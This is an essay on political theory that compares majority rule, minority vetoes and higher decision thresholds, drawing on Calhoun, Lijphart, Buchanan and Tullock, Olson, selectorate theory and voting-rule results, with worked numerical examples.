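The arguments against majorities and against ruling minorities can both be right, in which case nobody should hold unchecked power. John C. Calhoun, whom Madison was partly answering in his letter of 1833, took this view in *A Disquisition on Government* (published in 1851, a year after his death, and reprinted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Union and Liberty*). Calhoun began by claiming that people feel what happens to themselves more strongly than what happens to others. He concluded that rulers tend to sacrifice the people they rule, and that this is equally true of one ruler, a few or a majority.

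He granted that a minority can lose one election and win the next. If anything, he thought, this made oppression more likely, because parties that can lose power at any time fight more viciously over it. That is doubtful, since a majority that expects to lose one day also has a reason to set a good example.

Calhoun argued that voting makes politicians obey the voters but does nothing to stop some voters from robbing others, which they can do through laws that look fair. Suppose 100 people each pay ten coins in tax, and the government spends the 1,000 coins on salaries and contracts for a majority of 60. Each of the 60 gets back nearly 17 coins, a gain of almost seven, while each of the other 40 loses ten. But this reasoning leaves out what the money buys, such as a road that the 60 are paid to build and the 40 can also use.

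### Calhoun's concurrent majority

Under Calhoun's remedy, a law would need the consent of every major interest in the country. An interest might be a region, a class or an industry, and each would normally decide by its own majority. He called this the concurrent majority, as opposed to the numerical majority, which counts everybody together.

The two rules give different results in the community where 70 people speak one language and 30 speak another. Even with a decision threshold of 67, the 70 can ban the smaller language. Under Calhoun's rule, a ban would need 36 votes from the larger group and 16 from the smaller one, so any 15 members of the smaller group could block it. Those 15 could also block a law that the other 85 people wanted.

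Calhoun expected deadlock to be rare. He thought that because governments have to act, groups unable to act without each other would compromise to avoid anarchy, which he considered the worst of all evils. He pointed to juries, whose twelve members usually reach unanimous verdicts. But jurors have nothing to gain from the verdict, whereas a region may gain a great deal from a tariff. He also pointed to Poland, where a single member of parliament could block its business. By his account this system lasted for more than two centuries. It also let foreign powers paralyse the country by bribing a few members, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of Poland among themselves.

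Calhoun used his theory to defend slavery. In an 1837 speech to the Senate, printed in Teaching American History's *Slavery a Positive Good*, he said that slavery benefited both races. The vetoes he defended in *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States* would have let the southern states block any attempt to regulate slavery. Current (2021) recounts that Calhoun also proposed two presidents, one from the North and one from the South, each with a veto.

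Calhoun's theory would have given no veto to slaves, the people with the most to fear from the government. The census of 1850 counted about 350,000 slaveholders and 3.2 million slaves. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021) argues that anyone who borrows the theory should ask why Calhoun thought slaveholders deserved protection as a minority and slaves did not. Part of the answer is in the *Disquisition*, where he calls liberty a reward for the intelligent and virtuous, "not a blessing to be gratuitously lavished on all alike".

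Calhoun's conduct also counts against his prediction that a veto leads to compromise. In the 1837 speech he urged the Senate to refuse even to receive petitions against slavery, because he held "concession or compromise to be fatal". People who believe that will use a veto to keep what they have instead of compromising.

His motive does not refute the theory, and people with very different aims have found it useful. Lani Guinier, a black legal scholar, defended something like a minority veto to protect people shut out of politics by apparently fair rules, according to The New York Sun's *The Ahab of American History*. But slavery exposes a defect in the design. Somebody has to decide which groups count as interests, and groups that already have power are the most likely to qualify. A group veto also doesn't protect a minority inside the group. Ross Lence, in his introduction to the Online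 Library of Liberty edition, asks what would protect people from an overbearing majority within their own state.

### Lijphart's power sharing

The Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the modern form of this idea from the late 1960s. He wanted to explain how countries such as the Netherlands and Belgium stayed democratic although religion or language divided them deeply. His answer, which he called consociational democracy, has four parts:

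- The leaders of all the main groups govern together.
- Each group has a veto over decisions that affect its vital interests.
- Groups receive parliamentary seats, government jobs and public money roughly in proportion to their size.
- Each group runs its own affairs where it can, for example its schools.

Lijphart recognised the veto in his power-sharing system as Calhoun's concurrent majority. The system's other parts make the veto less dangerous, because a group that runs its own schools and holds cabinet seats has less to block. The system also assumes that members of every group can vote, which Calhoun's did not.

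Belgium has written a version of this into its constitution. Apart from the prime minister, half of the ministers must be Dutch speakers and half French speakers. Certain laws about the structure of the state need a majority in each language group as well as two thirds of all votes. These rules protect the French speakers, who are outnumbered, but agreement can take a long time. After the election of June 2010, the parties took 541 days to form a government.

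### The cost of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated such delays as one of two costs that a voting rule should balance. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available online at Econlib, they imagine a person choosing a decision threshold, k, before she knows which questions will come up or which side she will be on.

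The external cost, E(k), is the harm she expects from decisions that go against her. It falls as k rises, because a proposal that needs more supporters is less likely to pass without her. It is zero under unanimity, because she can block anything that would hurt her.

Reaching agreement also takes time and effort, called the decision cost, D(k). It rises with k, slowly at first and then very steeply. If a proposal needs 51 votes out of 100, its supporters can replace someone who demands far too much, but if it needs all 100, nobody is replaceable and each person can hold out for most of the benefit.

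The best threshold minimizes E(k) + D(k). The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a community of 100, comparing decisions about fences with decisions about taking people's houses. In this example, a bad decision about houses does ten times as much harm as one about fences.

| Votes needed (k) | Decision cost D(k) | External cost E(k), fences | Total, fences | External cost E(k), houses | Total, houses |
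|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 51 | 8 | 30 | 38 | 300 | 308 |
| 67 | 16 | 20 | **36** | 200 | 216 |
| 80 | 30 | 12 | 42 | 120 | 150 |
| 90 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 50 | **110** |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

For fences, 67 is the best of these thresholds. Raising the threshold from 51 to 67 removes ten units of external cost and adds eight of decision cost, but raising it from 67 to 80 removes eight and adds 14. For houses, the best threshold is 90, and even unanimity is better than a bare majority. Buchanan and Tullock likewise concluded that a community should use several thresholds, with the highest for decisions that threaten people's rights or property. Their example is a zoning board that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes what an owner can do with a plot.

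The rule in the top row lets any of the 100 people commit the whole community, so each can order repairs to his own street and send everybody the bill. This differs from a dictatorship, and Buchanan and Tullock thought the average taxpayer would do better under a single road commissioner. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Econlib), they wrote that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were all that mattered.

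They saw nothing special about simple majorities and wrote that 51 per cent did not seem much better than 49. But if 49 per cent is enough to decide, one group can order the fence built while a separate group of the same size orders it torn down, which can't happen when a decision needs more than half the votes.

A less obvious problem with high thresholds is that when the status quo is bad, the same people may suffer from every failure to agree. Buchanan and Tullock counted agreements that never happen among the decision costs, but they imagined a person who is equally likely to be on any side. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Anthony McGann both criticised high thresholds for favouring the status quo.

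The model depends on that uncertainty. Buchanan and Tullock compared the people choosing a constitution to players who settle the rules of a game before they know which rules will help them. They warned that the analysis has little relevance where class, race or religion divides a society into predictable coalitions and one of these has the advantage from the start. In the community with two languages, everyone already knows that a threshold of 51 favors the 70 over the 30. The model is therefore useful for decisions like fencing a pasture, where people change sides, but not for the cases that worried Acton most.

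Buchanan and Tullock also noticed that a community can reduce external costs without raising the voting threshold, by requiring laws to treat everyone alike. A majority then cannot single out its victims, so a lower threshold becomes acceptable. This works for taxes that fall equally on all, but less well for a law that forbids everyone to worship on Fridays, because it mainly burdens people whose religion calls for Friday worship.

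### Limits on power itself

The French politician Benjamin Constant, who had lived through the Revolution and Napoleon's reign, thought that people who argued about who should rule were overlooking the main danger, unlimited power. The revolutionaries had attacked the king's unlimited power and then claimed it for the people. In *On the Sovereignty of the People*, Constant wrote that such power is too much for human society and remains an evil whether one person, several or everyone holds it. He argued that its victims blame monarchy, then aristocracy, then democracy, when they should blame the amount of power.

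Benjamin Constant was partly answering Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had argued that people who give themselves to the whole community give themselves to nobody in particular. Constant replied that a whole community cannot arrest anyone or collect a tax. It has to appoint a few people to do so, and everyone else has to obey them. If the people's power is unlimited, whoever acts in their name has unlimited power too. This explains how majority rule can become minority rule even though the official theory stays the same.

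Constant thought that dividing power among several bodies was not enough, because they can join forces. He wanted to put personal freedom, religion, opinion and property beyond the reach of any government, so that no authority would be allowed to violate them, even with another's approval. The same objection applies to Calhoun's scheme. If every major interest agrees to silence an unpopular writer, the concurrent majority has approved it, and the writer has no interest group of his own to veto it.

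A weak government can also leave people at the mercy of their neighbours. The black Pennsylvanians whom Tocqueville described had the right to vote, but they needed magistrates strong enough to protect them at the polls. So the kinds of power a government has matter as well as the amount. For example, a state can have enough police to guard a polling station but no authority to close a newspaper.

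### Bills of rights and judicial review

Calhoun had already seen that written limits are hard to enforce against the party in power. That party will read its own powers broadly, and the weaker party will read them narrowly. Because the party in power commands the officials and soldiers, its reading prevails. He therefore thought a constitution was worth little unless the people it protected could enforce it themselves.

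Many countries now rely on judges to enforce rights. A bill of rights lists freedoms that ordinary laws may not violate, and judicial review lets courts refuse to apply a law that violates them. In 1943 the United States Supreme Court ruled that West Virginia could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. The children in the case were Jehovah's Witnesses, a small religious minority whose beliefs forbade the salute. Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the Court that a bill of rights exists to place certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities".

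Waldron objects that courts also decide by majority vote. People who care about rights still disagree about what those rights require, and so do judges. When the justices of the Supreme Court disagree, five outvote four. He therefore sees the choice as one between a majority of legislators and a majority of judges, and citizens can at least vote the legislators out. His argument applies only to societies with working elections and a general commitment to rights.

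The flag salute cases support him. In 1940 the same court had ruled by eight to one that schools could expel children who refused to salute. Three years later it ruled the other way by six to three. The Bill of Rights had not changed, but two new justices had joined and three others had changed their minds.

Madison complained that legislators judge their own cases, and one reply to Waldron is that judges seldom do. But judges have loyalties too, and rich or religious judges may favour people like themselves.

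The legal scholar Richard Fallon gave a better reply in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008), because it does not require judges to be wiser or fairer than legislators. Courts can only block laws, so a law that violates rights has to get past two bodies instead of one. If legislators pass ten such laws and judges strike down half of them, five people or groups escape harm. The judges will also strike down some harmless laws by mistake. Fallon thinks judicial review is still worthwhile if violating a right is generally worse than losing a harmless law.

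Fallon's argument has two weak points. If the judges share the legislators' prejudices, they will miss the same violations, as eight of the nine justices did in 1940. And some laws protect people from private oppression, so striking them down is also a serious harm, as when the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against child labour in 1918. His argument is therefore most convincing when a law takes away a freedom people already have, and much less convincing when people need a new law to protect them.

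The same problem arises in deciding how hard a constitution should be to change. Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many* describes some Americans who lost because the threshold for change was low and others who lost because it was high. In California, 52.3 per cent of voters were enough in 2008 to take away the right to same-sex marriage, which the state's highest court had recognised that May. The Equal Rights Amendment, meant to guarantee equal rights to women, failed in 1982 because only 35 of the required 38 states had ratified it.

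Schwartzberg accepts that protecting a short list of civil and political rights may justify a high threshold. She objects to it as a general remedy because it gives some citizens' judgments more weight than others' and creates a veto that anyone can use, including the powerful. Southern senators used such a veto to delay civil rights laws for decades.

### Few limits, but strong ones

In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) try to separate the limits on majorities that a democracy needs from those that damage it. They argue that no majority should be able to override individual liberties or the democratic process itself, but that the party or coalition with the most votes should govern and a majority of legislators should be able to pass ordinary laws. They compare this to football, where a rule against dangerous tackles is fair but a rule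 that starts one team a goal ahead is not.

Argentina shows why democracy needs protection from the winners of elections. Juan Perón won the presidency fairly in 1946, and his party took 109 of the 158 seats in Congress. The party impeached three of the five Supreme Court justices, which let Perón fill the court with supporters. It also made disrespecting the government a crime. An opposition leader soon went to jail. In Levitsky and Ziblatt's view, Argentine democracy was dead by the time Perón won again in 1951.

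In Thailand in 2023, a minority blocked the elected majority's choice of prime minister. Eight parties holding 312 of the 500 elected seats agreed on a candidate, but 250 senators chosen by the military also had a vote, and he lost. Levitsky and Ziblatt group this senate with the Electoral College, which has twice this century given the American presidency to the loser of the popular vote. They also include the filibuster, a U.S. Senate rule that lets 41 of 100 senators block most laws, and courts that strike down ordinary laws without protecting anyone's basic rights.

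Most of Calhoun's scheme fails this test, because a region's veto over tariffs has nothing to do with liberty or fair elections. A veto held by slaveholders fails more badly, since it denies liberty to others. The test is harder to apply to property. Owners who face heavy taxes may say that the majority is violating their rights, and the majority may say that it is making ordinary economic policy. Levitsky and Ziblatt admit that people will always dispute the exact scope of individual rights, so Waldron's question about who should decide it remains.

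The political scientist Barry Weingast thinks Levitsky and Ziblatt's list of limits is too short. Powerful minorities may overthrow a democracy that threatens their vital interests, as when Chilean landowners backed the 1973 coup against Salvador Allende's socialist government. On this view, even an unfair veto may be worth having if it prevents a coup. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept such bargains when a dictatorship is ending, as in Poland and South Africa, but see little need for them in established democracies. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden have few vetoes over ordinary laws, and in 2024 they scored between 97 and 100 out of 100 in Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties.

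These are rich countries with fairly low inequality, and Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves say low inequality is one reason elites there have less to fear from elections. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about what a poor and bitterly divided country should do. New Zealand is an awkward example for them because its courts cannot strike down an act of parliament. Its score of 99 suggests that Waldron may be right about societies where most people already respect rights.

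Elsewhere, the few remaining limits have to be strong. Levitsky and Ziblatt suggest that a constitutional change should need two thirds of both houses of parliament, or the approval of two successive parliaments. Hungary shows that the choice can matter. In 2010 the Fidesz party won more than two thirds of the seats in the country's single-house parliament with about 53 per cent of the vote. It passed a new constitution the following year, and went on to pack the Constitutional Court and redraw the electoral districts in its own favour. A two-thirds rule could not stop it. If Hungary had required the approval of two successive parliaments for all of these changes, Fidesz would first have had to win another election under the old rules.

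## Whether a larger ruling group takes less

A two-thirds rule did not stop Fidesz in Hungary, but rulers may hold back even where no law restrains them, because they live partly on what other people produce. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He started from the remark of an Italian villager who thought monarchy was the best government because the king owned the country, and the owner of a house fixes the wiring when it is faulty. Olson disliked the conclusion but accepted that an owner has a reason to look after his property. He came to think that a majority has a stronger reason than a king, even if it is just as selfish.

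### Roving and stationary bandits

Bandits who pass through a village once have reason to take everything, since the next gang will get whatever they leave. The villagers soon learn not to grow more than they can eat or hide, so there is little to steal. A bandit leader who can keep the other gangs out does better if he settles down and takes, say, half of each harvest. The villagers now have a reason to plant, and half of a large harvest is worth more than all of a tiny one. He also gains by protecting the villagers from robbery and murder, and by digging a canal if his share of the extra grain covers the cost.

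Olson called the first kind roving bandits and the second stationary bandits, and he thought most governments of large populations began with the second. His example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords like Feng taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money, but Feng also used his army against bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

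The settled bandit has what Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in the whole society's prosperity that gives him a reason to limit what he takes. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. But this restraint is limited. If he collects a third of any increase in income, a canal that costs him one coin must add three coins to the harvest before he breaks even, so he will neglect many projects that would make his subjects better off. He will also raise taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce what he collects.

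Even this restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose a mill is worth 1,000 coins and brings him 50 coins a year in tax. If he expects to fall within three years, he can collect at most 150 coins by leaving the mill alone, so he gains by seizing it. He may promise not to, but no court can enforce the promise. Olson thought subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and that many societies accepted hereditary rule for the same reason, even though a king's son is almost never the most talented candidate.

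Elected leaders often spend less time in office than dictators. But Olson argued that people can still plan for the long term where courts protect property and contracts from one government to the next. He claimed that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has ever respected its subjects' property and contracts.

### A majority that also earns a living

Olson did not assume that voters are kinder than bandits. He imagined a politician who buys a majority by taxing everyone and giving the money to his supporters. Those supporters also farm, trade or work for wages. When high taxes shrink the economy, they lose some of their earnings as well as tax revenue, whereas a ruler who lives entirely on taxes loses only the revenue.

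McGuire and Olson (1996) proved this formally in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. Under their assumptions, a self-interested majority that earns income in the market always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of the country's income, it redistributes nothing and taxes only to pay for public goods, such as roads and public order, that benefit everyone. They called such a majority "super-encompassing".

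A simplified example, which leaves out public goods, shows why. Suppose that a community would produce 1,000 coins a year without taxes, and that a tax rate of t reduces output to (1 − t) of that amount. (*Public production goods and excess tax burden*, a set of lecture notes on the McGuire–Olson model, uses this as an extreme case of the damage taxes do.) Everyone pays the same rate, including the rulers, who keep all the revenue. If the rulers earn a share F of all income, their total income, as a fraction of the 1,000 coins, is

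(1 − t)(F(1 − t) + t) = (1 − t)(F + (1 − F)t)

The first factor is the output that survives the tax. The second is the rulers' share of it, made up of their own earnings after tax and the revenue. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rate that makes the rulers richest:

t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

This holds while F is below one half. When F is one half or more, any tax would make the rulers poorer, so their best rate is zero.

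| Rulers' share of earnings (F) | Best tax rate for them | Total output | Rulers' total income | Everyone else's income | Everyone else's income without the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 44% | 556 | 278 | 278 | 900 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 625 | 313 | 313 | 800 |
| 40% | 17% | 833 | 417 | 417 | 600 |
| 50% | 0% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 60% | 0% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 400 |

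In this example, an autocrat who earns no income leaves everyone else with a quarter of what they would have had. Rulers who earn 40 per cent of all income leave them with more than two thirds. The rulers stop raising the tax once they have half of what the community produces, so a group that already earns half gains nothing from a tax. This cut-off depends on how much damage taxes do. If taxes did half as much damage, the rulers would gain from a tax unless they earned at least two thirds of all income.

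F is a share of income, though, so a large group has a small F if its members are poor. If the poorest 60 people out of 100 earn 30 per cent of the income, their best tax rate is 29 per cent. If ten landowners earn 55 per cent of it, their best tax rate is zero. In the model, therefore, majorities take less than autocrats who live on taxes, but not less than every ruling minority.

Small groups can also get their way inside a democracy. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than one per cent of the country's earning power. Its members bear less than a hundredth of the damage they do to the economy, so they have a reason to seek favours until the cost to the country is about a hundred times their own gain. He therefore warned that democracies will not necessarily redistribute less than dictatorships.

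### Why democracies often tax more

The prediction about taxes does not fit the figures very well. Dourado, in *An Olsonian puzzle*, compared 162 countries and found that the more democratic ones had larger governments. He roughly estimated that, in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 per cent of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5 per cent. He found the same pattern when he measured taxes instead of spending.

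Countries differ in many other ways, so it helps to compare the same country before and after its type of government changes. *Do dictatorships redistribute more?* (Kammas and Sarantides, 2019) did this with data on up to 146 countries between 1960 and 2010, and found no clear link between the type of government and total tax revenue. This contradicts the theory less than Dourado's result does, but it still doesn't show the lower taxation that the theory predicts.

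Pointing out that democracies spend the money on schools and hospitals, which benefit the taxpayers, is only a partial defence. In the formal version of the theory that Kammas and Sarantides set out, rulers with a larger stake in the economy spend a larger share of revenue on public services, but they also choose a lower tax rate. A selfish autocrat in this theory already taxes as much as he profitably can, so no democracy should be able to collect a larger share of income than he does.

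Real autocrats may be unable to collect that much. Taxing incomes requires honest officials and reliable records, and many dictatorships have neither. Autocrats may also take wealth in ways that don't appear in tax statistics, such as bribes, forced labour and the profits of state companies.

It also matters who ruled before. Suppose 20 property owners who earn 60 per cent of the income are the only voters. By the formula above, they vote for no redistribution. If everyone then gets the vote, and the poorest 60 people, who earn 30 per cent of the income, form the majority, the tax rate rises to 29 per cent. A well-known argument in economics, associated with Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, is similar. The voter in the middle usually earns less than the average, so she gains from a tax on everyone's income that the government shares out equally. Both arguments explain why a democracy might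 tax more than an oligarchy of the rich, and neither contradicts Olson's claim about an autocrat who lives on taxes.

The Dallas Fed's *What Do Majority-Voting Politics Say About ...* summarises another answer, from the economic historian Peter Lindert. He argues that large welfare states do little harm to their economies because they rely more on consumption taxes and less on income taxes. In the worked example, halving the damage from taxes would raise the best rate from 17 per cent to 67 per cent for rulers who earn 40 per cent of the income. It would also raise an autocrat's best rate, so Lindert's answer solves the puzzle only if democracies are better than autocracies at choosing taxes that do little harm.

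The theory is better at predicting what governments spend money on. Kammas and Sarantides found that democracies spent more on health and education, while dictatorships spent more on cash payments. In Greece, one of their examples, an elected government extended compulsory schooling from six years to nine in 1964. The colonels who seized power in 1967 cut it back to six. After democracy returned in 1974, compulsory schooling went back to nine years.

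Kammas and Sarantides also found, to their surprise, that taxes and cash payments reduced inequality more in dictatorships than in democracies. The difference was about 1.3 to 2.5 points on the 100-point Gini scale, compared with an average reduction of 5.2 points. The inequality figures for poorer countries are partly estimates. Kammas and Sarantides think old-age pensions explain much of the difference, since old people tend to be poor, but they cannot tell from their data how much of the money went to the needy and how much to the dictators' friends.

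### Buying supporters

Selectorate theory explains the difference in spending without relying on what the rulers earn. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, which corresponds to the ruling group, is the smallest set of people whose support keeps the leader in office.

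Suppose a leader has 1,200 coins to spend. She can give them to her supporters or build a water supply worth 30 coins to each of the community's 100 people. If she needs ten supporters, she can pay each of them 120 coins, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 51, she can pay each less than 24 coins, so they will prefer the water. The other 49 people, whose support she does not need, then get water too.

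The size of the selectorate matters because it affects how loyal a leader's supporters are. If she needs ten people and could choose them from 100, a supporter who helps a rival to power has perhaps one chance in ten of a place in the rival's coalition, so he will stay loyal for a modest payment. If she has only twelve people to choose from, he has little to fear from a change of leader, and she has to pay him more. A dictator who holds sham elections gets loyalty cheaply because nearly anybody could replace a disloyal supporter.

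Some of the cases that Kammas and Sarantides describe fit the theory well. The military government that ruled Argentina from 1966 to 1973 replaced part of the country's broad social security system with programmes for soldiers, police officers and civil servants. Brazil's military rulers extended pensions to peasants in 1971, partly to prevent unrest. In the mid-1970s Brazil was still a dictatorship, but its rulers needed more people's support because they wanted votes for the party they had created, so they expanded social security again.

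The statistical evidence is much harder to interpret. In the 2003 book, larger winning coalitions were associated with better results on nearly every measure, and life expectancy was almost 13.5 years higher with the largest coalitions than with the smallest. But most countries with large coalitions are democracies, and democracy might help for other reasons. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the book's method for separating the two effects instead credited coalition size with everything it had in common with democracy, exactly as if the calculation had left democracy out.

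When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 28 of the 70 results stopped being statistically significant, and another five became significant in the wrong direction. One of these five was government spending, which was now lower where coalitions were larger. The estimate for life expectancy had been more than four times too large.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the statistical point and ran new tests without the faulty method. This time coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than other aspects of democracy did. Clarke and Stone had instead measured coalition size relative to the selectorate, and found two results in the theory's favour and ten against. The original measure was crude, since it sorted the world's governments into five sizes of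 coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built a new measure from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions.

The dispute matters in practice because, if free newspapers and independent courts produce most of the benefits of democracy, a dictator who only enlarges his circle of supporters will do little for anyone else.

Comparing places under the same national government avoids some of this difficulty. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while districts with larger ones got better access to health care and more homes with electricity. They count the vouchers and roads as private goods and the health care and electricity as public goods. This classification is debatable, because anyone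 can walk on a road, while electricity in a home mainly benefits that household.

### Taking only from outsiders

The water supply reached all 100 people because nobody could keep it from the 49, but a government can often provide benefits that exclude some people. Arena and Nicoletti argue that the assumptions of selectorate theory do not clearly predict public goods, and that leaders with large coalitions may instead provide club goods, which benefit a whole group and leave out everyone else. If 60 people speak one language and 40 another, a school that teaches only in the first language is a club good. A larger ruling group shares such benefits more widely but may still give the minority nothing.

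The same problem is worse with taxes. The majority in the worked example held back because it had to pay its own tax. McGuire's later version of the model, in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015), explicitly makes the corresponding assumption that the tax is a simple flat one that does not discriminate among the people who pay it.

Suppose instead that the 60 earn 60 per cent of the income and can tax the 40 alone. The 40 would produce 400 coins without the tax, and a tax at rate t reduces this to 400(1 − t). Revenue is 400t(1 − t), which is highest when t is 50 per cent. At that rate, the 40 produce 200 coins, pay 100 and keep 100. Under a general tax, the best rate for the 60 was zero, and the 40 kept all 400.

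So the majority taxes the minority at the same rate an autocrat would choose for everybody, and leaves it with the same quarter of its potential income, though an autocrat has more victims. The tax brings the majority 100 coins but reduces output by 200. The size of the majority doesn't affect the rate, because F has dropped out of the calculation.

The 60 may have some reason to take less if they trade with the 40, who would buy less from them once impoverished. A rule that everybody must pay the same rate would limit the 60 more, because it restores the restraint that the worked example relied on. Buchanan and Tullock recommended equal treatment for a similar reason, but a majority can get round such a rule by taxing something that mostly the minority owns or buys.

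Autocrats can gain from discrimination too. Olson thought that Joseph Stalin's methods let the Soviet state take a larger share of output than any earlier government had. The state paid very low basic wages and offered rewards for extra work, so it could take most of what people produced without removing their incentive to produce more.

Olson's theory also assumes that rulers want only their subjects' output. Sixty people who hate the other 40 may be willing to lose money by driving them out. Louis XIV's persecution of the Protestants drove many skilled craftsmen out of France, and he continued it despite the loss.

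Being useful to the rulers does not always protect people, either. Olson noted that the simplest hunting and gathering societies had almost no slaves, because captives could not produce enough to make guarding them worthwhile. Slavery became common in more advanced farming societies, where captives produced enough to justify the guards. A slaveholder's stake in his slaves' output gives him a reason to feed them, but also to stop them from leaving.

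Rulers' self-interest gives even less protection to people whose work the rulers do not need. In the 1830s the elected governments of Georgia and the United States forced the Cherokee off their land. The Cherokee had no vote in either government's elections. White settlers wanted the land and could farm it themselves or with slaves, so they had little to lose from the removal of the Cherokee.

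## Whether a veto protects minorities

A veto protects whoever prefers the status quo, which suits some minorities much better than others. A veto could have saved the Cherokee, who only needed the government to leave them where they were. It would not have helped the slaves who later worked that land, because slavery was already legal and a veto cannot change existing law.

A higher decision threshold lets a smaller minority block a change, whoever its members are. In a group of 100 with a threshold of 67, any 34 people have a veto, whether they are the poorest 34 or the richest. Schwartzberg calls such a threshold a blunt instrument because it cannot protect only vulnerable minorities.

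### How often a voter loses

Like Buchanan and Tullock, Douglas Rae (1969) considered someone who has to choose a voting threshold before she knows what she will be voting on. He assumed that she wants to lose as rarely as possible, and found that a simple majority serves her best. Taylor (1969) proved this result in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

Suppose five voters are deciding on a change that needs three votes to pass, and each favours it with probability one half, independently of the others. For any one voter, the other four can vote in 16 equally likely ways. If she favours the change, she loses when fewer than two of the others agree with her, which happens in five of the 16 cases. If she opposes it, she loses when at least three of the others favour it, which also happens in five. Her chance of losing is therefore 5/16, or about 0.31.

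If a change needs four of the five votes, a voter is much safer from changes she dislikes, since all four of the others would have to favour them. But she then needs three allies for any change she wants, and she won't have them in 11 of the 16 ways the others could vote.

| Votes needed | Chance that she wants a change and it fails | Chance that she opposes a change and it passes | Chance that she loses |
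|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.031 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.47 |

Under a unanimity rule, nobody can impose a change on a voter who opposes it, but she still loses almost half the time because any other voter can block the changes she wants.

*The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) reviews later work showing that a simple majority still gives the highest total benefit when some voters are more attached to the status quo than others. The result does require the possible gains from a change to match the possible losses.

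### When a bad change is worse than a missed one

Now let an unwanted change cost her c times as much as missing a wanted one. Multiplying the chances in the table by 32 to clear the fractions, her expected cost is 5 + 5c if three votes are needed, 11 + c if four are, and 15 if all five are. Of these three thresholds, three votes is best when c is below 1.5, four when c is between 1.5 and 4, and unanimity when c is above 4. (If c is below two thirds, a threshold of two would be better still, so a minority could force changes on everyone else.)

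There is a quicker way to get these numbers. Raising the threshold from three to four makes a difference only when exactly three people favour the change. Three people then miss something they wanted and two escape something they didn't, so the higher threshold is worth having if 2c is more than 3. In general, raising the threshold from k to k + 1 in a community of n people is worthwhile if

c > k / (n − k)

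In a community of 100, a threshold of 67 is best only if making an unwanted change is about twice as bad as missing a wanted one, and a threshold of 90 is best only if it is between eight and nine times as bad.

Supporters and opponents of high thresholds disagree mainly about this asymmetry. Rae complained that Buchanan and Tullock had in effect assumed a large c. They may be right about some decisions, since people plan their lives around existing laws, and a family that loses its house usually suffers more than a family that fails to get one. Law & Liberty gives a different reason for making spending bills harder to pass. It argues that special interests have too much influence over these bills, so a bare majority of legislators is poor evidence that a bill is good.

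But c varies from person to person. A black American in Mississippi in 1922 had more to fear from the lack of a federal law against lynching than from almost any law Congress was likely to pass, so c for someone in that position was well below one. Anyone who says that vetoes protect minorities is therefore claiming, usually without saying so, that minorities have more to fear from new laws than from existing ones.

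The stakes can also differ between the two sides of a vote. Suppose that whenever the five voters split three to two, each loser has twice as much at stake as each winner. If each winner gains one unit, the winners gain three in total and the losers lose four. Schmitz and Tröger show that in cases like this, before voters know which side they will be on, they can all expect to do better under a rule that tosses a coin when the vote is close than under majority rule.

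A threshold of four gives the same average result in this example, but it helps the two only when they want to keep the status quo, whereas the coin gives them an even chance whichever side they are on. Letting the two win every time would be better still, but voters could then gain by lying about what they want. Schmitz and Tröger also show that a simple majority remains the best of these rules when strong feelings tend to be shared, as they might be during a military threat.

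### How a higher threshold can hurt the smallest group

Anthony McGann shares Rae's doubts and goes further, arguing that majority rule protects minorities better than any higher threshold does. In one of his examples, eight voters are split among three positions, with three at the first, three at the second and two at the third, and each wants the outcome to be as near as possible to her own position. The positions could be, for instance, three hamlets at the corners of a triangle, whose eight households are deciding where to hold a weekly market.

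If five votes are enough, any two hamlets can decide together, so the hamlet of two households is as useful a partner as either of the others. No market site is secure, because some pair of hamlets can always find a place nearer to both.

If six votes are needed, the two larger hamlets are the only pair with enough votes. They will want the market somewhere on the straight line between them, and once it is there, no six households will agree to move it. The smallest hamlet has lost all its influence, although people often raise thresholds to protect groups like it.

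If a move needs seven votes, all three hamlets have to agree, so the market stays where it is, provided that is inside the triangle. McGann treats this as a tyranny of the status quo. But the seven-vote rule also gives the smallest hamlet a veto, which helps it a great deal if the market is already nearby. The example shows that a higher threshold can hurt the smallest group, but not that it always will.

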